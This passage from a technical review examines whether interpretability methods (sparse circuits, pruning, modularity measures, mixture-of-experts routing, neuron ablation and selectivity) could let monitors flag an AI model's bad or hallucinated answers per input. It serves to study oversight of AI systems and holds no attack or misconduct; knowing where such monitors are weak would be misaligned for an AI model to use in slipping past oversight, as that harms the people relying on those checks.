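This is the best example so far of a sparse network yielding knowledge about single decisions. The researchers used the circuit to predict which inputs the model would get wrong. The depth channel also supplies a number for each input, so a monitor could flag lists that leave this number close to the threshold. The researchers did not build such a monitor, so nobody knows what share of the model's bracket errors on ordinary code it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The result on dense models also limits what the example shows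 about sparsity. Sparse weights helped people discover the flaw, but once they knew about it, they could check the inputs to any model for long lists.

The simplified description of the bracket circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, leaves out much of the network. The circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the attention channels and neurons that the description omits have another 1,217. The team also removed some parts by hand as redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide the search. They are more optimistic about string closing, where the main components have 41 connections and the circuit uses 9 of them.

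### Circuits that fit the task but not the model

A small circuit that performs a task may still work differently from the full model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated OpenAI's experiment with models trained on short English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model in two tasks about pronouns. In a third task, about question marks, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was modest.

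Drori then tested pruning on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task was easier, since it needed only about 10 nodes, but a small, accurate circuit is still weak evidence that the model works that way. Some nodes also changed their role when Drori removed the rest of the network. In one circuit, a node's final activation depended on the gender of the first name in a sentence, but in the full model it did not.

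Another of Drori's tests bears more directly on single inputs. It used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right next word is "him", for Leo. The two people had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model got 81% of those prompts right. Using such a circuit to predict the model's decisions would have given wrong answers on most same-gender prompts, even though the circuit did well on the prompts used for pruning.

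Drori attributes the failures to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, so the model's normalisation layers amplify whatever is left. Fixing the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. It helped a larger model's circuits generalise to same-gender prompts but made a smaller model's circuits worse. Drori also set removed activations to zero, while OpenAI had used averages, and concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits of around 100 nodes. The failures therefore may not fully apply to OpenAI's own circuits. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard, tested by replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs.

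### Single weights and single neurons

Looking for a circuit requires choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, ran the model on ordinary text and recorded where its predictions changed most. From those places, a language model proposed up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in OpenAI's model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

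Each rule was scored by comparing how much the loss rises when the weight is removed everywhere with how much it rises when the weight is removed only where the rule does not apply. If the loss rises by 0.0010 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75%, and keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always applies would pass.

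The researchers then tested each weight's best rule on ten new stretches of text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's model passed, compared with about 10% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small conventional language model. The comparison between Drori's two models is the cleanest because they share an architecture and training data. The rates depended on which language model wrote the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order regardless.

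Each rule makes a checkable prediction about particular tokens, so this experiment is closer to the level of single decisions than a count of connections is. However, the rules predict where removing a weight would change the output, not whether the output is wrong or harmful. They also don't explain what the weight does in those places. The rules rarely depend on anything beyond two or three neighbouring tokens, so the method may miss weights with a clear but more complicated role.

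Even in the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the nonzero weights failed the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of the parameters have an explanation, but that majority includes the weights that are zero, which have no effect on any decision.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer model on children's stories, making its activations sparse instead of its weights. Its neurons were easier to describe than those of an equally capable dense model, with description accuracies of 0.866 and 0.605 respectively. The sparse model was also much wider, which gives each neuron more room to specialise, so the researchers trained a dense model of the same width. Its description accuracy was 0.667, which suggests that width accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

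They also extracted circuits for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. When they set every MLP neuron to zero except a circuit of 11, the model kept about 95% of that probability. Setting those 11 to zero instead reduced it to about a fifth. Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to keep 95% of the probability, although one prompt needed 49 and another fell short even with 50.

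A circuit that is sufficient for a decision may still leave out much of what supports it. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but without them the word still had 90% of its original probability, so other neurons must have supported the same answer.

These circuits explain single decisions, but the experiment covered only easy ones. The model gave the obvious next word a probability above 80% on all 16 prompts, so none were errors or close calls, where a monitor would be most useful. The researchers extracted circuits only from the sparse model, so the results do not show how much sparsity reduced the circuits' size.

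Another of their experiments suggests why a probe may not need readable neurons. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from a mixture of about 150 sparse neurons, which made it hard to describe. But the activity associated with one sparse neuron was mostly concentrated in about 20 dense ones. A linear probe can put weight on 20 neurons at once, so with enough labels it might recover a concept that no single dense neuron represents. Korznikov and colleagues did not train such a probe, but they have released 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels that others could use to try it.

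### Sparse final layers and human predictions

Among these experiments, a human study in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) came closest to testing predictions of a model's individual decisions. Wong and colleagues changed only the last layer of a trained network. In an image classifier, this layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of features, which are the activations of the layer before it. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, every class uses all 2,048 features. Wong and colleagues refitted the last layer with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, until each class used only 20 to 30 features. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

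They then showed online workers pictures illustrating five of the features used for a class, with the features' weights but not the class's name. The workers had to choose which of three photos the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense one; guessing would give 33%. The results held whether or not the correct photo belonged to the class, so the workers were predicting the model's behaviour and not just recognising the object.

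Some of the difference follows from the design. Five features are about a fifth of those the sparse layer uses for a class but a tiny fraction of 2,048, so a five-feature explanation covers more of the sparse layer's sum. This greater coverage still helps a person with limited time.

The sparse final layer raised people's success at predicting the model from near chance to 63%, but it did not change what a probe could detect about a photo. The sparse and dense final layers read exactly the same activations, so if a probe is trained on those activations, each photo's score is the same with either layer.

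Wong and colleagues also found that setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet. They showed workers these misclassified images and a picture of the feature responsible, without giving the true or predicted class. The workers saw the feature's pattern in about 71% of the images, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. This is good evidence about why the model made those errors. But the method starts from a prediction already known to be wrong, and a monitor would first have to detect the error.

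In the same paper, the researchers fitted a sparse final layer to a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had trained to avoid bias against identity groups. The features showed that the classifier had learned to treat words for these groups as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the verdict to non-toxic 74% of the time with the sparse layer and 62% with the original dense one. The dense model already had the flaw, but it was harder to see there. As with the long lists, sparsity helped people form a hypothesis that they could then test on a dense model.

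### Sparse attention and pruned networks

An attention layer gives each position in a text a weight, and sparse versions set many of these weights to exactly zero. If the words at the remaining positions determined the output, one could explain every decision from the weights alone. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on three text-classification datasets. They compared the attention weights with two estimates of each word's influence: how steeply the output changes with the word's embedding, and how much deleting the word changes the output.

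Attention usually operates on internal vectors, each of which already combines information from many words. In a transformer that classified film reviews, sparse attention matched the influence of these vectors better than ordinary attention did, with a rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.76. But it matched the influence of the words themselves less well, with a correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.67, so a person reading the sparse weights would get a worse picture of which words mattered.

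The evidence against sparse attention is mixed. The deletion measure barely changed in the same transformer, and in a recurrent network on another dataset, the correlation with the first measure rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Neither measure shows for certain what a model relied on. Meister and colleagues also mention a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention helped explain decisions. These results all concern explanations of single decisions, and the study did not test whether attention weights could flag bad decisions.

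The easiest way to get a sparse network is to prune a trained one. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights of a ResNet-50, reset the rest to their values from early in training and retrained the network. At each stage, they counted how many of 2,048 units responded to a recognisable concept, such as a texture or an object. A unit counted if the image regions that activated it overlapped enough with regions people had labelled with the concept. The number stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then fell along with accuracy. Pruning did not make the units easier to interpret. The study measured units over a whole dataset and did not examine individual decisions.

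Zhang studied decisions more directly by extracting circuits from a pruned vision transformer, each reproducing the model's choice of whether an image belongs to a given class. Zhang scored circuits by their agreement with the model, including on its mistakes, and compared them at equal levels of agreement. After pruning removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights, the circuits contained about a third or a ninth as many weights as those in the dense model. But they used slightly more of the model's nodes, 15.8% compared with 15.0%. The circuits had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Zhang concludes that sparser weights are not evidence of simpler decisions.

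OpenAI's 16-fold difference is also a count of connections. Any set of nodes has fewer connections between them in a sparse network, so the count could fall even if the circuit involves just as many nodes. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in the pronoun tasks, which suggests that training with sparse weights does something that pruning does not. Zhang's explanation is that training under a sparsity constraint can organise a network's computation around that constraint, while pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Zhang has not tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

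### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of that capacity. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser also makes it less capable. A year after OpenAI's paper, Barez and colleagues still describe it as challenging to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The evidence for weight sparsity therefore comes from models that complete simple Python code, and it is uncertain whether their circuits would stay small for behaviour that anyone needs to monitor. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

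Sparse activations seem much cheaper, at least in small models. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the final loss of their 35 models:

$$L \approx 1.696 \, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

Here M is the number of neurons in an MLP layer divided by the size of the residual stream, and K is the number of neurons that can be active at once. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss, but making the layers about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. The trade-off gets worse in the widest and sparsest model, where 23% of the neurons practically never activate, compared with 3.5% in the model that the researchers studied in detail. They derived the formula from five-layer models, so it may not hold for large ones.

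Gao and colleagues hope to avoid the drawbacks of weight sparsity by using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained a sparse model along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They then changed a sparse-model channel that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

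Both examples are preliminary, and they involve steering a model, not detecting what it is doing. The team proposes training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. If a channel in the sparse model tracked deception, it could be translated into a probe for the dense model. One could then compare that probe's error rate with that of a probe trained directly on the dense activations.

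## Experiments that measure or train for modularity

Modularity could help a monitor in a way that sparsity alone would not. If one group of neurons handled requests for malware and another handled requests for recipes, recording which group was active would help a monitor tell the two apart. Researchers can measure how cleanly a network's connections divide into groups, but even cleanly divided groups may handle the same kinds of input.

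### The normalised cut

The usual measure treats a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the edges. For neurons divided into groups X₁, …, X_k, the normalised cut, or n-cut, is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here W is the total weight of the edges leaving a group, and vol is the sum of its neurons' edge weights, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end.

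Suppose neurons A and B in one layer connect to C and D in the next. The edges A–C and B–D have weight 4, and A–D and B–C have weight 1. Each neuron's edge weights sum to 5, so any pair has a vol of 10. Grouping A with C and B with D leaves a total weight of 2 crossing between the groups, which gives an n-cut of 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Grouping A with D and B with C gives 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6. A lower n-cut means a more modular grouping. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge weight that crosses its boundary, which is 20% for the first grouping and 80% for the second.

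The n-cut does not account for the inputs or the signs of the weights. It depends on the sizes of the weights, so rescaling neurons can change it without changing what the network computes.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) applied the measure to small image classifiers after pruning 90% of their weights. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide each network into four groups, then compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies with weights shuffled within each layer. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing were more modular than every one of their copies, or than about 99.7% of random networks with the same sparsity and weights. So were seven of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, but only one of ten trained on small photographs. Five of the photograph networks were less modular than all their copies.

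The effect is smaller than it sounds from the 99.7% figure. In the clothing networks, about 47% of a group's edge weight crossed its boundary, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The paper describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

### Modularity without meaning

The follow-up study, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested whether this structure depends on learning anything meaningful. The researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels, and this time divided each network into 12 groups. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels and were no more modular than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout (a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training) memorised every label and were more modular than all their shuffled copies.

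On average, 73% of a group's edge weight crossed its boundary in the memorising networks, compared with 74% in similar networks trained on digits. By this measure, networks that had only memorised an arbitrary list were about as modular as networks that recognise digits with 98% accuracy. The groups in the memorising networks cannot represent digits or any other concept in the images, because the images contained none.

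The study also made networks modular by design. Before training, the researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, weakened the connections between neurons with different tags and strengthened the rest. After training on digits and pruning, the share of edge weight crossing between groups was 48% instead of 74%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The n-cut would have been low whether or not training gave these groups distinct functions.

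Another experiment tested whether different parts of a network process different kinds of input. The researchers trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, expecting them to develop specialised regions and so be more modular than networks trained on either set alone. Instead, their n-cuts fell between those of the networks trained on digits and those trained on lines. The line pictures were very artificial, so the result is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that a monitor could identify the kind of input from the active region.

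Networks did become more modular, relative to their shuffled copies, when each image contained two different digits side by side and the label was the last digit of their sum. A network can process the two halves separately before combining them. But it has to process both halves of every image, so even if a completely separate group of neurons handled each half, both groups would be active on every input, and a log of active groups would be the same for all of them.

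### From connections to functions

*Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) notes that modularity has no agreed definition, and lists the independence of modules and their specialisation as separate properties. A structural module is a group of neurons that connect mainly to each other, while a functional module is a group that does a particular job. The n-cut measures only structural modularity.

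Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether structural groups of neurons are also functional groups. They removed structural groups from image classifiers and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size in the same layer. The structural groups were more likely than random ones to be unusually important, although the typical structural group often was not. For most structural groups, a single synthetic image could also excite the group's neurons more strongly than was possible for random groups, which suggests that neurons in the same structural group respond to related features.

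If a group were responsible for particular classes, removing it should hurt performance on those classes much more than on others. In almost every test, Hod and colleagues found no sign of this, and the damage was often spread more evenly across classes than when random groups were removed. Knowing that one of these groups is active would therefore be little help in predicting which class the network will choose. The 2020 paper had likewise reported that its methods for studying its own modules left the researchers "unable to infer any aspects of the behavior of the network".

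### Brain-inspired modular training

*Seeing is Believing* tries to make modules visible by training for them. It places every neuron at a point in space and charges the network for long connections, much as a brain has to spend energy and volume on long nerve fibres. The training loss becomes

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum d\,|w|$$

where the sum runs over all connections, w is the weight, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty (there is a similar term for biases). A weight of 0.5 costs twice as much on a connection of length 2 as on one of length 1. Every few hundred steps, the method also looks for important neurons that could swap places with another in the same layer to shorten the connections. A swap only reorders neurons, so by itself it helps a person looking at the diagram but not a linear probe, though it affects which weights the penalty shrinks next.

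The resulting diagrams are clear on toy problems. One network had to compute two formulas that use different inputs:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

One network trained on two formulas split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another learned to combine permutations of four objects, and one of its neurons showed whether each permutation was even or odd. That neuron could serve as a simple per-input monitor for that one property.

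A third network learned addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, and its diagram showed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The paper compares the way the modules work together to voting. A monitor would find all three involved in an ordinary decision and could not attribute the answer to one of them. The diagram shows how the network is organised, but a monitor for wrong answers would still need a way to detect when the voting produces one.

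### Modules in game-playing agents

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* extends this approach to reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act by trial and error. Its agents move around small grids to reach a goal or a key, and in some games they must also avoid moving obstacles. Each agent uses a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained with a penalty on long connections.

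The researchers detected modules automatically in three steps:

1. A standard graph algorithm groups neurons by the strength of their connections.
2. The same algorithm groups them a second time by how closely their activations rise and fall together across many inputs.
3. The method merges neighbouring structural groups as long as this makes them more isolated or brings them closer to the activation-based groups, so that the combined score rises.

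This method uses evidence about function as well as structure, but neurons whose activations correlate may still have different functions, so the researchers also intervened on the modules. In the three-dimensional game, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key game, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95%. Reversing the signs of that module's weights instead changed the ratio of successful to failed up and down moves from 37:1 to 1:103. These modules have identifiable functions, unlike the groups in the memorising networks.

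It is less clear what a monitor would gain. If an agent moves up into an obstacle, activity in the up–down module adds little to what the move itself shows. The monitor has to detect whether the move is a mistake, and the intervention results are frequencies over 10,000 episodes, not predictions about single moves. The researchers varied the penalty and measured its effect on modularity and success, but they did not train a monitor for collisions at each setting. Doing so would directly test whether more modular agents are easier to monitor.

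Their clearest safety-relevant finding came from a Pong-playing agent. The trained network had only one sparse module, but its diagram showed strong connections from the opponent's position. The opponent always follows the ball, so the agent had learned to rely on the opponent's position and would be vulnerable to an opponent that played differently. Retraining without that input removed the dependence with little downside. As with the bracket-counting circuit, a simpler network helped people find a weakness that affects a whole class of inputs.

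In the other games, average success fell at the penalty where modules emerged, by 11% to 13% in the obstacle games and by 0.8% in the key game.

### When the module in use is on record

Mixture-of-experts models avoid the problem of detecting modules. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router gives every expert (a sub-network) a score for the current token, and only the highest-scoring experts run. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and uses 8 per layer for each token. That allows about 1.4 trillion combinations in one layer, and a monitor can record which combination runs for every token.

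The router's scores are a linear function of the token's vector, so a linear probe on the scores cannot detect anything that a linear probe on the vector would miss. However, a probe on Qwen3's routing may need fewer labelled examples, because it has only 128 inputs per layer instead of 2,048.

If the choice of expert depended only on the token itself, a routing log would add no information beyond the text. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that, in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, the latents of a sparse autoencoder predicted which experts would run far better than statistics about single tokens or pairs of tokens did, so routing also depends on context. Inferring a feature from an expert is harder, because many features can lead to the same expert. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) found that single routing decisions are coarse, with each expert receiving many different tokens. As its title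 suggests, a token's path through several layers may be more informative than any one expert.

*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) notes that earlier work found little specialisation by subject in Mixtral and clearer patterns in OLMoE. It advises against giving an expert a universal label. Instead, it feeds a vision-language model's routing into an "absence detector", a trained classifier whose result determines the prompt for a second look.

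### Routing and behaviour

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) ran the most detailed test of how routing relates to behaviour in *Routes of Reasoning*. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 330 mathematics problems and split its written reasoning into about 79,000 short segments. Another language model labelled each segment as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. They then used linear probes to predict each token's segment label from either the router's scores or the residual stream.

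They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the result over the six labels. Always guessing the most common label scores 0.096. A probe on one layer's router scores reached 0.608, and the best probe on one layer of the residual stream reached 0.658. Combining the router scores of nine layers gave 0.659. Router scores therefore keep most of the information about these labels in far fewer numbers, but they did not outperform residual stream activations.

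The result does not depend on recognising stock phrases such as "Wait". Routing scored 0.709 when used to predict whole segments, compared with 0.566 for word frequencies. The result also partly carries over to other subjects. The researchers picked the ten experts most associated with a behaviour on one dataset and used them to rank segments from another. The average AUROC was 0.768, ranging from 0.863 for reflection to 0.631 for execution.

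These are real per-input predictions, but they are of limited use for oversight. The labels describe what a segment does, not whether it is correct. They also came from a model that read the text, so a monitor could get them the same way, although a probe would use less compute.

The names given to experts can also be misleading about their exact function. Suppressing 200 experts associated with planning shortened answers by 22% on 100 mathematics problems, but the model still planned. Wang and colleagues examined 314 points in another Qwen model's reasoning where it had found an answer and was about to start a new stage. With normal routing, the model next planned to try a new approach in 23 cases and to wrap up in 23. With the planning experts suppressed, it planned to try a new approach in 11 cases and to wrap up in 68. The experts therefore affected which plan came next.

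### Routing and errors

Even a real association between one expert and false statements may be too weak to use. An expert in Qwen3 runs on 8/128, or 6.25%, of tokens on average. Suppose one expert runs at this rate overall but on 12.5% of tokens in false statements, which make up 1% of all tokens. When it runs, the chance that the token is part of a false statement is only 0.01 × 0.125 / 0.0625, or 2%. A useful monitor would have to combine many such signals.

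*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) does this for false or unsupported answers. One of its signals is the effective number of experts, which has the same form as the participation ratio but describes the experts used in a single answer. Another is the router's entropy, which is high when the router spreads its probabilities over many experts. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting false or unsupported answers on five sets of questions.

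| Signal or detector | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Best single routing signal on Gemma 4 | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Hidden-state score, without routing | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| HaluNet, a trained detector without routing signals | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| Full detector, with routing and other signals | 0.882 | 0.912 |

On Gemma 4, router entropy was lower for bad answers, although high entropy was expected to indicate that a question lay outside the model's knowledge. A rule that flagged high entropy would therefore have done worse than chance. The best single routing signal on Gemma 4 was much weaker on OLMoE. Routing can predict errors, but the useful signal has to be found separately for each model.

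The full detector was the most accurate on both models, but only slightly ahead of HaluNet. It also uses hidden-state and attention scores, so its result does not show how much routing contributed. The same detector did worse at identifying which tokens were false, with AUROCs of 0.736 and 0.753. Although the model has to choose its experts anyway, some of the signals also require comparing the experts' outputs, and collecting the full set made generation take about 2.5 times as long.

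### Confining a capability to known modules

Developers can also decide in advance which module should learn a capability. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* describes one method for doing this, gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Training normally updates all of a network's weights on every example. Gradient routing blocks some of these updates, so that certain examples change only the parts of the network that developers assign to them. For instance, developers might reserve one module for examples about dangerous biology.

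This would give the module a known purpose, so researchers would not have to infer one afterwards. But developers must identify the relevant examples before training, so it helps less with capabilities nobody anticipated.

To be useful for monitoring, the reserved module would have to be active when the model uses the capability and inactive otherwise. Showing that removing the module removes the capability would not establish this. The module might also be active on ordinary biology questions. Removing it would then still work as intended, but flagging its activity would produce many false alarms. Testing the module as a monitor would require measuring its error rates on labelled harmful and harmless requests, including harmless ones on closely related subjects.

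## Ablation studies of neuron importance and selectivity

Researchers ablate single neurons as well as whole modules, and rank the neurons by how much worse the network performs without them. A monitor needs neurons whose activations differ between good decisions and bad ones, and the top-ranked neurons don't necessarily have this property.

### How an importance score is made

As in the small network earlier, an importance score usually averages the effect of setting a neuron to zero. If the effect is measured as the increase in loss, the score of neuron j over N test inputs is

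$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L_{-j}(x_i) - L(x_i)\right]$$

Here L(xᵢ) is the normal loss on input xᵢ, and L₋ⱼ(xᵢ) is the loss without neuron j. Some studies use the drop in accuracy instead of the rise in loss.

Suppose an image classifier is tested on 10,000 images, 100 from each of 100 classes. Neuron A is active only on the 100 images of one class, which the network labels correctly with the neuron and incorrectly without it. Neuron B has the same activation on every image, and setting it to zero shifts the network's scores enough to turn 300 correct answers into errors. Removing A lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point and removing B lowers it by 3, so B ranks higher in importance. But A by itself detects its class perfectly, while B can't be used to monitor anything because its activation never changes.

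Replacing B's activation with its average would change nothing, so B's importance would fall to zero. The choice also matters in real networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that replacing units with their average did more damage than setting them to zero, and used zero for their experiments. (A unit here is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, the whole grid of activations that one filter produces.)

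Gains and losses in accuracy can also cancel. If removing A also corrected 100 errors in other classes, its importance as measured by accuracy would be zero, even though the classification of every image in its own class depended on it.

### Selectivity as a guide to importance

Many researchers have looked for neurons that respond mainly to one class, on the assumption that these matter most. Morcos and colleagues measured this with a class selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience:

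$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₋max is its average activation over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if the averages are the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

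A unit with a selectivity of 1 can still be a poor detector. For example, a unit that is active on one cat picture in 100, and on nothing else, has a selectivity of 1 but misses 99% of cat pictures.

Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Morcos and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.095 between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. In networks trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information, which can also be high for units that respond to several classes, gave similar results.

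The researchers also removed more and more units from each of 192 networks, trained with various settings, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Networks that were more robust to this damage tended to be more accurate on new images (rank correlation 0.914). This result is useful for choosing between networks, but it does not help identify which of a network's answers are wrong.

*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews two objections that later studies raised to judging selective units by removing them one at a time. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective unit can reduce accuracy on particular classes and raise it on others, leaving total accuracy almost unchanged. The affected class was not always the one the unit responded to most, so even a per-class importance score may not identify what a unit detects.

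The other objection is that networks contain redundant units. If two neurons carry the same signal and the next layer uses whichever is larger, removing either has no effect, but removing both destroys the signal. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the results of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but when they removed many units together, the results suggested that selectivity is beneficial. Redundancy is a problem for importance scores but not for monitors, since a monitor could read either neuron.

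### Training networks for or against selectivity

Removing a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding average selectivity to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here μ_SI is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α discourages it.

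Discouraging selectivity raised the accuracy of one image classifier by over 2%. In another, average selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network less accurate. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for highly selective combinations of units and found that training had suppressed those too, so the selectivity did not seem to have moved from single units into combinations.

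This is good evidence that per-input readability does not require selective units, at least for the classes a network learns. The output layer of these classifiers works much like a set of linear probes, and it still identified the class of most images when the units below it were barely selective.

The selectivity index measures the difference in activation relative to the overall level of activation, while a probe's accuracy depends on the size of the difference relative to the noise. Suppose a unit averages 10.2 on one class and 10 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group. Its selectivity is only about 0.01, but a threshold of 10.1 separates the two groups almost perfectly.

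Selective units may still matter during training. Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training* that these units appeared in the first few passes through the data and then became less common. Suppressing them in this early phase harmed the final network, but suppressing them later had little effect.

### Sparse units and human understanding

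A unit that is rarely active might be easier for people to understand, whatever its importance. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on 767 units from nine image models. They showed online workers nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then asked which of two new images activated it more. Workers chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

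The researchers then checked whether a unit's activation pattern predicted how well people understood it. Sparseness, measured as the average share of zeros in a unit's activations, had only a weak, non-significant relationship with the workers' scores. The share of images on which the whole unit was inactive was not strongly related to the scores either. Contrast, meaning how sharply activation varied between parts of an image, had rank correlations with the scores that ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across networks.

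These results are compatible with those of Korznikov and colleagues, whose activation-sparse model had neurons that were easier to describe. Korznikov and colleagues changed how a network was trained, while Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within networks not trained to be sparse. Training for sparsity may help even if a unit's natural sparseness is uninformative.

The 80% figure also depends on using extreme images. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the very top, performance dropped sharply. People who recognise what activates a unit most may therefore be bad at predicting its response to more ordinary inputs, which a monitor also has to score.

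### Average scores and single inputs

To find out which neurons mattered for one decision, researchers can compute an attribution on that input alone. One such measure is CETT, which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, use to study hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. For neuron j at token t, it is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|z_{j,t}\,w_j\|}{\|h_t\|}$$

where z is the neuron's activation, w is its vector of outgoing weights and h is the total output of its MLP layer. Suppose a layer has two active neurons, which contribute (6, 0) and (0, 8). The total is (6, 8), which has length 10, so their CETT values are 0.6 and 0.8. If the first neuron is inactive on the next token, its value there is zero, however important it is on average.

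CETT measures a neuron's share of one layer's output, but later layers may not use that contribution. Ablating the neuron on a single input measures its effect on the answer for that input. In the 100-class example, this would show that neuron A determined the classification of an image from its class. Here too, ablating one neuron can have little effect if redundant neurons compensate for its loss.

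An average importance score can help researchers decide which neurons to remove to shrink a network, and an attribution can be evidence of what contributed to one answer. Neither is enough to flag a bad answer, because a neuron can contribute just as much to a correct one. A monitor also needs labelled examples to learn which patterns of activity go with errors, even when the most important neurons have been assembled into a circuit.

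### Small sets of neurons that predict hallucination

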